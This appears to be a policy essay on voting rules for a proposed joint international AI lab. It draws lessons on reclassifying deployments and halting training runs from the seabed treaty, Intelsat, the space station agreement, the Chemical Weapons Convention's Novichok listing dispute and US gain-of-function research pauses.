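In Forethought's lab, L is a simple majority and H, the threshold for deployment, is two-thirds. If a simple majority can reclassify a disputed deployment, a simple majority is enough to approve it. If reclassifying takes 60%, approval effectively takes 60%, and if it takes two-thirds, the deployment rule applies in full. Raising the reclassification threshold, C, beyond two-thirds, as the Security Council did by requiring every permanent member to agree, gives the objectors no extra protection on the motion itself and only makes honest reclassification harder.

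Members may vote differently on the two questions. Suppose 70% vote to treat some use of a model as ordinary research, but only 55% vote for the use itself. The use is then relabelled as ordinary research and goes ahead with 55%. This design seems fine to me, because some of the people who opposed the use agreed that it didn't need the harder vote.

A more serious problem is that the council might reclassify a whole class of future motions at once, while the argument above covers only one motion. Suppose that in the lab's first year the United States persuades partners holding 15% of the vote to declare all internal use of models ordinary research, perhaps by offering them computing time. Its own 52% would then be enough to approve the internal use of every later model, including models far more capable than any the partners had in mind. The partners would have permanently given up their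 say over internal use in exchange for a one-time benefit.

If only voting equity counts, the United States could reclassify internal use by itself at the first meeting, while it still held 67.5% of the votes, and keep the benefit after its share fell to 52%. Only a condition on the number of founding members would prevent this, and only if it also applied to classification.

The seabed treaty partly settles in advance which vote a question needs. Its clause on disputed questions applies when a question comes up, so on a narrow reading, a decision to relax the default voting rule covers only that question. Under Article 161(8)(f), if neither the treaty's lists nor the Authority's regulations assign a voting rule to a decision, the Council must choose one by consensus, in advance if possible. A lab could similarly make it much harder to reclassify a class of activities than a single activity.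 It could also let reclassifications lapse whenever it trains a substantially more capable model.

### The clause makes halting harder

All of this assumes that a motion permits something, so nothing happens if it fails. But if a motion to halt a training run fails, the run continues.

Suppose members with 60% of the vote want to halt a run, which takes only a simple majority. A member that opposes the halt argues that the motion is really a change to the lab's scaling policy, which takes two-thirds. If the lab has copied the seabed clause word for word, the dispute itself moves the motion to the higher threshold. Moving it back also takes two-thirds, so the 60% can't do that, and the run continues.

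Any member can raise this objection against any halt. With C equal to H, the formula gives an effective threshold of H for a disputed halt, as it did for deployments. The lab therefore no longer has the easy halt vote it was supposed to have. Even the United States, which could have ordered a halt alone with its 52%, would now need votes from other members.

The seabed treaty lets the Council issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to suspend mining, but this power was never easy to use. Under the original treaty, an order needed three-fourths of the votes and lasted no more than 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus, so one member could let a suspension lapse by objecting. The paragraph with those conditions no longer applies under the 1994 agreement. An emergency order now seems to need the ordinary two-thirds with no chamber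 opposed, so three investor countries could block it.

Approving a mine is much easier. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days. Wolfrum notes that two members of the consumer or investor chamber can be enough to save a plan. He presents several of these rules as safeguards for mining, and they suit companies that need to know they can keep a mine they have paid for. A lab that wants to be able to stop dangerous work needs the opposite arrangement.

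The treaty's delays would also help whoever wants a run to continue. One-fifth of the Assembly can postpone the first vote on a question of substance by up to five days. A quarter of the members can ask an international court's seabed chamber whether a proposal is lawful, and the Assembly can't vote until it gets the answer. For matters that need consensus, the process can take about a month, because the Council's president has 14 days to find out whether anyone objects and three more to convene a conciliation committee, which has another 14 to report.

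To avoid these problems, the lab should compare the rules by how much support the activity needs to go ahead, the scale used earlier to define "stricter". A disputed halt motion would then stay under the easy halt threshold until enough members voted to move it. Following the logic of the seabed clause, moving an activity out of the stricter rule should take at least as much support as the activity would need under that rule. That is two-thirds for a deployment, and half where a halt passes by simple majority, because members with half the votes could have defeated the halt anyway.

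If less than half of the vote can halt a run, a simple majority should not be enough to reclassify a halt motion. Suppose the lab sets the halt threshold at 40% so that the smaller members can stop work over American objections, and they vote for a halt with 48%. If a simple majority can reclassify the motion as a policy change, the United States does so with its 52%. The motion then needs two-thirds and fails. Under the halt rule, the run would have needed more than 60% to continue, so reclassification should also take more than 60%.

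The table compares three versions of the clause in a lab where halting requires a simple majority and deploying requires two-thirds. In each case 60% of the votes favour the motion, and everyone votes the same way on the label.

| Rule for disputed motions | Motion to deploy a model | Motion to halt a run |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority decides the category | Model goes into use | Run stops |
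| The higher majority applies, as in the seabed clause | Model waits | Run continues |
| The rule under which the activity needs more support applies | Model waits | Run stops |

Under the last version, a minority that can easily halt work will be tempted to use halt motions to set policy, for instance by stopping all training until the lab admits a new member. The lab could limit these motions to naming the activities that must stop, with no conditions attached. It could also give halts an expiry date, but if renewing a halt took a larger vote than ordering one, opponents of the halt could wait for it to expire.

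### Intelsat's chairman

Intelsat's permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), set different rules in different bodies for deciding which vote a question needed. In both the Assembly of governments and the meeting of organisations that had invested in the system, often telephone companies, each member had one vote. Matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority, and procedural matters needed a simple majority. A simple majority also decided whether a matter was substantive or procedural. This is close to the UN General Assembly's rule and has the same weakness.

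A Board of Governors ran the business. It was designed to have about twenty governors, plus up to five for regional groups. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, but two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him. Each governor had one vote on this, regardless of investment.

Whether a question was procedural or substantive mattered more on the Board, because it changed how votes were counted as well as how many were needed. Each governor had one vote on procedural questions, but votes on substantive questions were weighted by each investor's use of the satellites, up to a cap of 40% for any governor. Forethought describes the cap as one of the concessions that ended American dominance. A substantive motion needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes or all but three of the governors, whatever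 their shares.

On a Board of twenty, a governor with 40% could therefore block the first route to a substantive decision alone, but needed three allies to block the second. If the chairman called the same question procedural, that governor had one vote in twenty. Before the Board could vote on whether a question was procedural or substantive, the governors would have had to agree whether to weight their votes. The treaty avoided this problem by giving the decision to the chairman and fixing one way of counting votes for any challenge. This is a plausible reason for using a chairman here and a majority elsewhere, though the treaty doesn't explain the choice.

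Because the presiding officer ruled on the label, Intelsat's Board could settle it in the meeting where it came up, and a challenge took only one further vote. Challenging a ruling was also easier than in the Security Council, where abstentions helped the president. In 1948, six Council members voted against a ruling by its French president and only two voted to uphold it. Under Intelsat's rule, those six votes would have overturned the ruling, if abstentions don't count as votes.

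If the chairman decides how to classify a contested activity, it matters who chooses the chairman. Intelsat's treaty let the Board write its own rules for that election and use any voting method it thought appropriate. Investors who could control the election would also have had considerable influence over later disputes about classification. A lab that lets its chair classify activities should probably set the election method in its treaty and require the winner to have broad support.

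The challenge rule is a weaker check than it appears to be, because a minority can uphold the chairman's ruling. On a Board of twenty, overruling him takes 14 votes if everyone takes part, so seven governors can keep his ruling in place. Suppose the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal adopted this rule with one vote each, and the chair ruled that internal use of a model was ordinary research. Overturning the ruling would take six votes, so the United States and three allies could uphold it against the other five. The United States could then approve the use with its own 52% of the vote. If the use had gone to a deployment vote instead, those five countries could have blocked it under the proposal's main text.

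To fix this, the lab could let a chair's ruling that moves an activity to the stricter rule stand unless two-thirds vote to overturn it, and require two-thirds support for a ruling that moves an activity to the more lenient rule. For deployments, the chair would have no more power to weaken the threshold than the seabed clause gives the members. Halts would instead need the thresholds worked out above. In either case, the lab would still get a fast provisional answer.

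### A partner that judges its own use

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries each supply parts of the International Space Station. Their 1998 agreement dedicates the station to peaceful purposes. Under Article 9(3)(b), the partner that provides an element of the station decides whether any proposed use of that element is peaceful, and the other partners have no vote.

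Under this rule, the provider acts as a check only when another partner wants to use its equipment. If the United States wants to run an experiment in the European laboratory, Europe can refuse because it doesn't consider the experiment peaceful. But if the United States wants to run the same experiment in its own laboratory, it makes that judgment itself and has an incentive to approve.

Self-judging has advantages for the partners. The provider knows its own equipment, can answer without calling a meeting, and doesn't have to reveal the details of a sensitive experiment. These terms may also have made it easier for governments with different ideas about military research to join a station, since none had to accept the others' definition of "peaceful".

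The neighbouring paragraph of the same article requires notice to all the partners and consensus among them for a proposed use by a country or company from outside the partnership. The partners thus kept joint control over admitting outsiders, although they gave it up over what each partner did with its own equipment.

A joint AI lab could not be divided as neatly as the station, whose laboratories are physically separate and each have an identifiable provider. The lab's members would pay for a model together, and if one of them used it to write code for a more capable successor, the consequences would reach all the others. If each government could decide whether its own use counted as deployment, one member's consent would be enough in practice.

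Half of the rule might still be useful. A country that hosts one of the lab's datacentres could have the right to refuse an activity it considers a deployment until the council has held a deployment vote, but not the right to clear its own activities. Under the space agreement, a partner also may not use its judgement about peaceful purposes to keep another partner from using the station's shared resources, such as power. A lab would need a similar limit so that a host could not hold up work the council had already approved.

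## Chemical weapons: declarations, expert assessment and appeal

A voting clause helps only after members have started to argue. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause on disputed majorities, but it also tries to settle most questions earlier. Under a system in place since 1997, members declare their work under categories that the treaty fixes in advance. A technical staff checks the declarations and assesses proposed changes to the categories, and any member can take a disputed change to a meeting of all the governments.

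The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs it. All members sit in the OPCW's Conference, which normally meets once a year, and 41 sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors and chemists.

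### What members declare

The register is based on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz explain in *Updating the CWC* (2020) that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedule 2 chemicals could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. Schedule 3 chemicals are widely used in industry.

A country may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. At least 180 days before a new production facility opens, the government must send the secretariat the facility's location and a detailed technical description. Every year it must also declare what the facility will make the following year, including each chemical's name, structure, expected quantity and purpose. After that year ends,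 a second declaration reports what the facility did. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes don't have to declare anything.

Schedule 2 declarations cover industrial plants that handle more than a set amount a year, from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical. The government names the plant and its owner, and lists the chemicals, the quantities and the purposes. Its forecast for the next year is due 60 days before the year begins, but extra activities planned after that need only five days' notice.

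The five-day rule would suit a joint AI lab better than the 180-day one, because the lab's researchers would often change their plans. The lab could ask for long notice before a large training run and only a few days' notice before another experiment of a kind already on its register.

The treaty also defines the activities it covers. "Production" means forming a chemical through a reaction, "processing" means a physical step, such as purification, that leaves the chemical unchanged, and "consumption" means turning it into another chemical. A plant manager can therefore look up which term applies to a given step. A lab's register would need similar definitions of "train", "fine-tune" and "use".

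The schedules determine how closely the treaty monitors and restricts a chemical, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A lab could likewise write a halt to cover any work that advances the halted model, whether or not the register lists that work.

### When a declaration is missing or wrong

Each government classifies its own work and can start without the secretariat's approval. Inspectors check the work later. At a Schedule 2 plant, they compare the declared quantities with the actual ones and look for signs that the plant is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They have a fair chance of catching a plant that has declared itself in too lenient a category. Failing to declare a plant at all is a more serious breach, but it is harder to find because undeclared plants get no routine inspections.

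A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or ask the Executive Council to obtain one. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in the other country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

Disputed work also continues by default, since nothing in these procedures makes a government suspend an activity while others question how the government declared it. If the Executive Council concludes that something is wrong, it asks the government to correct it by a certain date, and the Conference can later restrict the member's rights. The convention therefore applies the more lenient rule to interim status, and partly compensates by making inspections hard to block.

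Governments don't always use the formal procedure, even for grave accusations. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the United Kingdom told the Executive Council that Russia was probably implicated and had for years failed to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia denied involvement and suggested that the British use the treaty's clarification procedure. The British never used it, presumably because they expected another denial. A lab's technical body would be in a stronger position if the disputed work ran on the lab's own computers, since it could read the logs without a government's permission.

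### Two routes for changing the treaty

Members can usually look up a chemical's category. The harder disputes are about chemicals that are on no list. To list one, members have to change the treaty, and Article XV provides two ways to do that.

A full amendment needs a special conference, which takes place only if a third of the members ask for it. The amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against. Every member that voted for it must then ratify it, so one government can block it at either stage.

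Technical changes to the treaty's annexes take the simpler route:

1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it to all the others. Any member may add information.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the treaty.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council considers the proposal, including whether it qualifies for the simpler route, and recommends that the members adopt or reject it.
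4. Members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If even one member objects, the Conference decides at its next session. It rules on the proposal itself and on whether the proposal qualified.
6. An approved change binds all members 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Executive Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period. Nobody has to ratify it.

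Article XV makes the Conference's ruling a matter of substance, so the Conference decides by consensus if possible and otherwise, after a 24-hour delay, by two-thirds of the members voting. Two-thirds can therefore decide that a change is technical and then adopt it, although a single member could have vetoed it as a full amendment. In the formula for the effective threshold, H is a majority with nobody against, while C and L are both two-thirds, so the effective threshold is two-thirds. The convention's clause on disputed majorities wouldn't help a lone objector, because it covers only whether a question is one of substance.

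The drafters limited this risk by specifying in the treaty which procedure many changes must follow. Changes to the lists of chemicals always use the simpler procedure, while changes to the rules on challenge inspections never can. Members can argue only about changes to the rest of the annexes, which qualify for the simpler procedure only if they are purely "administrative or technical". A lab's treaty could likewise provide that adding a new type of experiment to the register is always a technical change and that altering the deployment threshold never is.

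### Two proposals for one list

Britain identified the Salisbury poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The poison wasn't on any schedule, so the routine declarations for listed chemicals didn't cover it, although members must declare any chemical weapons they hold, listed or not. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, including the family that contained the Salisbury agent.

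Russia submitted a rival proposal six weeks later, with five groups of chemicals. The first two were a narrow selection from the joint proposal's families, and the third was a single related compound. The fourth contained carbamates, a different class of nerve agents that the United States had once researched. The fifth contained chemicals that some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks.

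The dates below come mainly from the Conference's two decisions, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The day counts start when the Director-General received each proposal. The Director-General received Russia's on 30 November, a day after the date in the Conference's decision.

| Step | Limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
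|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General receives it | None | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Executive Council acts | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 (day 90) | 25 February 2019 (day 87) |
| A member objects | 90 days from the recommendation | 9 April 2019 (day 175) | 9 April 2019 (day 130) |
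| Conference decides | Next session | 27 November 2019 (day 407) | 27 November 2019 (day 362) |
| Change takes effect | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 (day 600) | 7 June 2020 (day 555) |

The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia "disassociated itself", according to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), putting its disagreement on record without blocking the decision. The dispute was over which chemicals belonged in Schedule 1. The members also considered whether the proposal qualified for the simpler route and agreed that it did. The treaty requires that route for every change to the lists, so there was little to discuss, and the case doesn't show how the OPCW would handle a real dispute about the route.

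In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019), Russia's ambassador complained that the secretariat had ignored information from Russia when it evaluated the joint proposal. He also wanted the Executive Council to consider the two proposals together, but said this request had failed on formalities. The first complaint is more serious because Article XV allows any member to supply information. The Director-General did circulate the Russian material a week before he issued his evaluation, but this doesn't prove that his staff used it.

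The secretariat then assessed the Russian proposal and objected mainly to group five. Under the treaty's guidelines, whether a chemical belongs in Schedule 1 depends on, among other things, whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, how toxic it is, and whether it has much peaceful use. Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom*, reported the secretariat's conclusion that group five did not meet these criteria. Britain agreed. It could accept groups one to four, but not a decision that included group five.

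The draft decision, which put all five groups into one vote, failed on 25 February. The carbamates were rejected along with group five, although many delegations had been content to list them. A lab could avoid this by ruling on each disputed activity separately.

### A failed vote with two meanings

The day after the vote, the secretariat told the members the result. It treated the failed vote as a recommendation to reject the proposal and started the 90-day period for objections. Russia disputed this in a diplomatic note, *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019). Russia argued that the Executive Council had only declined to recommend adoption, that recommending rejection would have required a separate decision, and that the secretariat had no authority to interpret the vote.

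Russia had a point. The Executive Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. If 20 members want to recommend adopting a proposal and 21 want to recommend rejecting it, neither recommendation can pass, and Article XV doesn't provide for this case. The coding model raised the same difficulty, because neither side had two-thirds.

Russia's reading did not clearly help Russia, though. If the Executive Council had made no recommendation, members had nothing to object to, and a proposal goes to the Conference only if a member objects. Taken literally, Russia's reading would have left the proposal stuck. On the secretariat's reading, the proposal would have failed after 90 days unless someone objected. Russia could hardly object without admitting that the Council had recommended rejection, which may be why Burundi objected instead. CWC Coalition's *The 24th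 Conference of States Parties* (2019), a daily report on the meeting, dates Burundi's objection to 9 April, the same day Russia objected to the joint proposal.

Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, which never ruled on who was right. Its decision on the Russian proposal refers only to the "outcome" of the February meeting and to an objection to the secretariat's note. As with the complaint by Syria and Lebanon in 1946, the members proceeded without settling a procedural question. A lab would do better to put the answer in its treaty, as the seabed treaty does for mining plans on which its Council fails to act. A cautious lab could provide that the technical body's ruling stands if its council can't agree by the deadline.

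### How much the experts decided

In late April 2019, Russia suggested talks to merge the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused to merge them, but consultations followed over the summer, and the secretariat took part. On 24 September, Russia submitted a new version without group five. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. According to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), the adoption took a few seconds and a single strike of the gavel.

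The secretariat had no vote in these decisions. The Director-General told the Executive Council that his staff had presented their assessment and that the decision was now up to the members (OPCW, *Opening Remarks of the Director-General*, 2019). Still, the outcome matched the assessment that Stewart described, in that groups one to four were included but not group five. Costanzi and Koblentz attribute Russia's retreat partly to the secretariat's finding and partly to the sponsors' refusal to merge the texts.

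The finding on group five is weak evidence of the experts' influence, because British scientists had reached much the same view and Britain might have opposed the group anyway. Group four, the carbamates, is better evidence. These chemicals had nothing to do with Salisbury, and the proposal to list them came from the government that Britain held responsible for the attack. Britain still supported the listing and cited the secretariat's analysis. If the members had simply voted with their allies, the proposal would probably have failed.

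The experts could do this because the question was mostly about chemistry. Two days later the same Conference had to vote on its budget, which included money for a team that identifies who has used chemical weapons. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, gives the result as 106 to 19, with 17 abstentions. Laboratory analysis could not have settled whether the OPCW should assign blame at all. In a joint AI lab, the question of whether a model can design a dangerous virus resembles the one about the carbamates, while the question of whether internal use counts as deployment is closer to the budget dispute.

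In the budget vote, the majority had 85% of the votes cast for or against, far above two-thirds. If there had been no deal and governments had split in a similar way over the joint proposal, Russia could not have stopped it in the Conference. Russia's right to object gave it time, and perhaps some bargaining power over its own list.

### Broad entries and secret ones

The two sides also disagreed about how broadly to describe the chemicals. The joint proposal covered whole families with carbon chains of many lengths, while Russia's first two groups covered only a few of the shortest chains. Stewart warned that such narrow entries would create loopholes for close relatives of the Salisbury agent. Shulgin objected that the broad entries covered chemicals that might not exist, and pointed out that one example in the joint proposal had almost three times the molecular mass of the substance found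 in Salisbury.

Events favoured the broader approach. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing the rest of the family to which Russia's single compound belonged. The members had not done so by August, less than three months after the new entries took effect, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, apparently with an unlisted Novichok of a related type. The agent was still unlisted in 2022, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*. Using it was illegal anyway, but a laboratory making it would not have had to declare it under Schedule 1. Similarly, an AI lab that registered "fine-tuning model A on coding tasks" would need a new entry when its staff moved to model B, whereas "fine-tuning any model above a certain size" would cover both.

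Secrecy is a further problem for a register. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, kept them out of the treaty negotiations, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly to avoid publicising a new class of weapon. Britain raised a similar worry in 2019 about details in Russia's papers. A lab's members could face the same problem, since a description precise enough to classify a dangerous training method may also let others copy it. The technical body might have to see the full entry while the governments see only a summary, which would make an appeal to the council harder to argue.

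### Six hundred days

The Conference settled the dispute over the joint proposal 407 days after the Director-General received the proposal, and the change took effect on day 600. The experts' evaluation took 59 days. The longest stage, from Russia's objection to the Conference's decision, took 232 days, more than half of the 407.

If nobody had objected, the members would have approved the joint proposal in mid-April 2019 and it would have taken effect around October. After failing to persuade the Executive Council, one government delayed the new rules by about eight months without needing any allies. The delay did some good, because during it Russia dropped group five and the members reached a consensus that had looked unlikely in February.

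The chemicals stayed off the lists while the members argued. Costanzi and Koblentz point to a Russian research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok work began. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. If it finished the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new entries, which don't apply to facilities a country has already dismantled. If a lab leaves disputed work under the lenient rule until a ruling comes, its staff have a similar incentive to finish the work first.

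For AI work that changes within weeks, these delays would make the ruling almost useless. A lab that spent two months training each model, one after another, would finish six in 407 days and be well into a seventh. A nerve agent remains just as toxic throughout a long dispute, but the lab might have stopped using the disputed model by the end of it. The ruling would then matter only if the council had framed the question to cover the model's successors.

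Shorter deadlines would not be enough for a joint lab. Even if no one objects, a change under Article XV can take 360 days: 90 for the recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before the change takes effect. If a lab cut each period to a tenth, it would still need 36 days, and a disputed case would also have to wait for a council meeting. The OPCW can accept long waits because its general ban still applies during them.

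A lab would therefore need to change what an objection does. Under Article XV, an objection suspends a recommendation whichever way it goes. A lab could instead let its technical body's ruling take effect at once, and stay in effect during an appeal, if it moves an activity to the stricter rule. A ruling that moves an activity to the more lenient rule would take effect only after the time for objections had passed or the council had decided. If the experts wrongly moved an activity to the stricter rule, good work would stop until the council met, so the treaty should require the council to meet within days of an appeal rather than at its next regular session.

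## Pathogen research: deciding which projects a halt covers

The Salisbury nerve agent stayed under the lenient rule while governments argued over whether to list it. The US government did the reverse in 2025, when it halted funding for dangerous research on pathogens. Officials paused every project that the halt might cover before deciding which ones it did cover, and a year later the projects were still awaiting a decision.

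The halt concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or easier to spread, for instance to predict how a virus might evolve or to design a vaccine. An earlier halt ran from 2014 to 2017. Both are good evidence about what happens after a halt begins, when someone has to decide which existing projects must stop. They offer no evidence about voting thresholds, because the White House ordered both without a vote.

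### The 2014 pause

In October 2014 the White House stopped funding new gain-of-function studies of the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whether or not the government funded it, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. Studies of naturally occurring viruses could mostly continue.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, defined the paused work by its result. The definition, reproduced in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, covers research that increases these viruses' ability to cause disease, by making them more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets. The problem is that a scientist may not know whether an experiment will have this result until it is over.

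Researchers therefore had to ask NIH whether the halt covered their projects. NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reported that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading influenza researcher, said he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way. NIH had an ad hoc committee of its own scientists for doubtful cases.

One of the committee's notorious cases involved EcoHealth, an American organisation with an NIH grant. In May 2016, EcoHealth told NIH that its Chinese partners had already built hybrid SARS-like viruses. It proposed testing how well these could infect cells and animals, and making more hybrids from MERS. NIH managers referred the proposals to the committee, which let the experiments go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by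 the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know.

The committee may have applied the definition correctly, but it considered the project only after the first hybrids existed, and it belonged to NIH, which was funding the research. Anyone who already distrusted NIH had little reason to accept the committee's ruling.

The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and introduced a new policy on which risky studies could get funding (Grens, *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens*). Under that policy, a panel in the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. A 2024 policy was supposed to clarify which experiments needed the panel's review. Critics had long argued that none of these policies restrained the most dangerous work, according to the magazine *Reason* (2025). This history probably helps explain why NIH's leaders were unwilling to rely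 on their staff's judgement in 2025.

### Seven outcomes and any pathogen

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. The 2014 pause had named three groups of viruses, but the order applied to any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease. Research counted as dangerous gain-of-function if it could have "significant societal consequences" and sought or achieved at least one of these outcomes:

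- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The outcomes are fairly concrete, and a microbiologist can often predict whether an experiment will produce one of them. The condition about societal consequences is much vaguer, and NIH's notices to researchers did not define it.

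A lab might expose tuberculosis bacteria to an antibiotic and study the survivors to learn which genes protect them. This produces resistant bacteria on purpose, so the experiment achieves a listed outcome. Whether it is dangerous in the order's sense depends on how likely the bacteria are to escape, and on how much harm one more resistant strain could do when many already exist. Competent reviewers could disagree about this, and a reviewer whose job was to avoid any risk of breaching the order would call the experiment dangerous.

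NIH's first response, its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May, stopped new applications for covered research. The agency also intended to suspend ongoing funding once it had guidance, and asked grantees to look for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research in their own work and plan how to halt it safely. It also dropped the 2024 policy, which had been due to take effect on 6 May. The replacement was due within 120 days, so the halt began before anyone had settled how to decide what it covered.

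NIH's own laboratories had a better procedure. In a memo of 8 May, *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Schor (2025) explained that biosafety officers were going through the projects in the agency's biological registration systems and would contact scientists after confirming that the order covered their research. Scientists who suspected that it did could pause their work before the official determination, but did not have to. If they paused, they could let animal experiments wind down as planned, provided they infected no more animals.

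This combined a register with a technical body, and the disputed work could continue in the meantime. The register presumably saved a lot of time, because the officers already had descriptions of the projects. The allowance for animals is also sensible, since a scientist cannot pause work on an infected animal for three months and then resume it. An AI lab can usually save the state of a training run and restart it later, so an immediate stop would damage its work less, although expensive chips might sit idle.

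### Less than two weeks to report

On 18 June NIH put the planned suspension into effect with a second notice, *Implementation Update* (2025). The agency would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other projects "meeting the definition" at least until the new policy was in place, and would accept no requests for exceptions.

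Grantees had until 30 June to review all their ongoing NIH-supported work, including unfunded collaborations, and had to immediately report any covered project that NIH had missed. The deadline was 13 days after the notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

A scientist who reported a project would lose its funding for an unknown period and could not ask for an exception. One who left it out could argue, often sincerely, that the work had no significant societal consequences. The notice included no specific penalty for misjudging this. Such self-reporting probably misses many borderline cases, so NIH had a reason to search its own files as well.

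### The list that NIH staff shortened

The search led to a dispute inside NIH. The director's office asked NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to identify projects that could fall under the order's definition. Staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

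This is the leadership's own account, from an NIH statement posted on X that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate and said officials would make the final determination later, under the oversight policy that the White House science office was to designate. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, cites a Washington Post report that Memoli overrode agency experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

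The two accounts largely agree on what happened. They disagree about whether the staff were entitled to take a project off the list.

The leadership argues that listing projects and classifying them are separate jobs, and that the staff had been given only the listing. There is a good reason to separate them, because if the people who compile a list can also delete entries, whoever makes the final decision will never see any projects they deleted by mistake. The institute also had an interest in the result, since it had funded many of these projects. The statement on X did not mention this, but a year later NIH's director praised the "independent, top-down assessments" in the replacement policy (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

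However, NIH's own June notice weakens this argument. The notice suspended projects "meeting the definition", so someone had to judge which projects met it. It also required grantees, whose funding depended on the answer, to make this judgement about their own work, even though NIH's experts were not allowed to make it.

In practice the halt became broader than the notice, covering projects that might meet the definition as well as those that did, although nobody had changed the definition. By July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described the paused work as research identified as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research under the agency's 2025 notices. The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), also describes the order as suspending "potential" research.

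A joint lab's council could easily have the same argument. Suppose it votes to halt training runs that make models better at designing pathogens, and the staff then stop every run that might do so. Some members who voted for the narrower halt might have opposed the broader one. The council should therefore state in the motion whether a halt covers only activities that meet its description or also those that might, and who may clear an activity in the second group.

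### The scientists' case

Treatment Action Group argued that the suspended tuberculosis work was ordinary science. Most of the studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. In others, researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium. NIH had flagged twelve of the awards under the order's entry on drug resistance, but the group thought these studies addressed resistance that already existed.

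The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint in a letter to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations. The letter, ASM (2025), reported that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. It also cited reports that agencies and their staff disagreed about how to apply the order.

Both organisations have a stake in this research, and some of their evidence doesn't address whether it should be done at all. Treatment Action Group points out that every suspended award had passed peer review and complied with the rules on biological hazards. Those checks show that the science was good and the laboratory precautions were adequate, but a government might still decide that nobody should do a well-run experiment because its result would be too dangerous.

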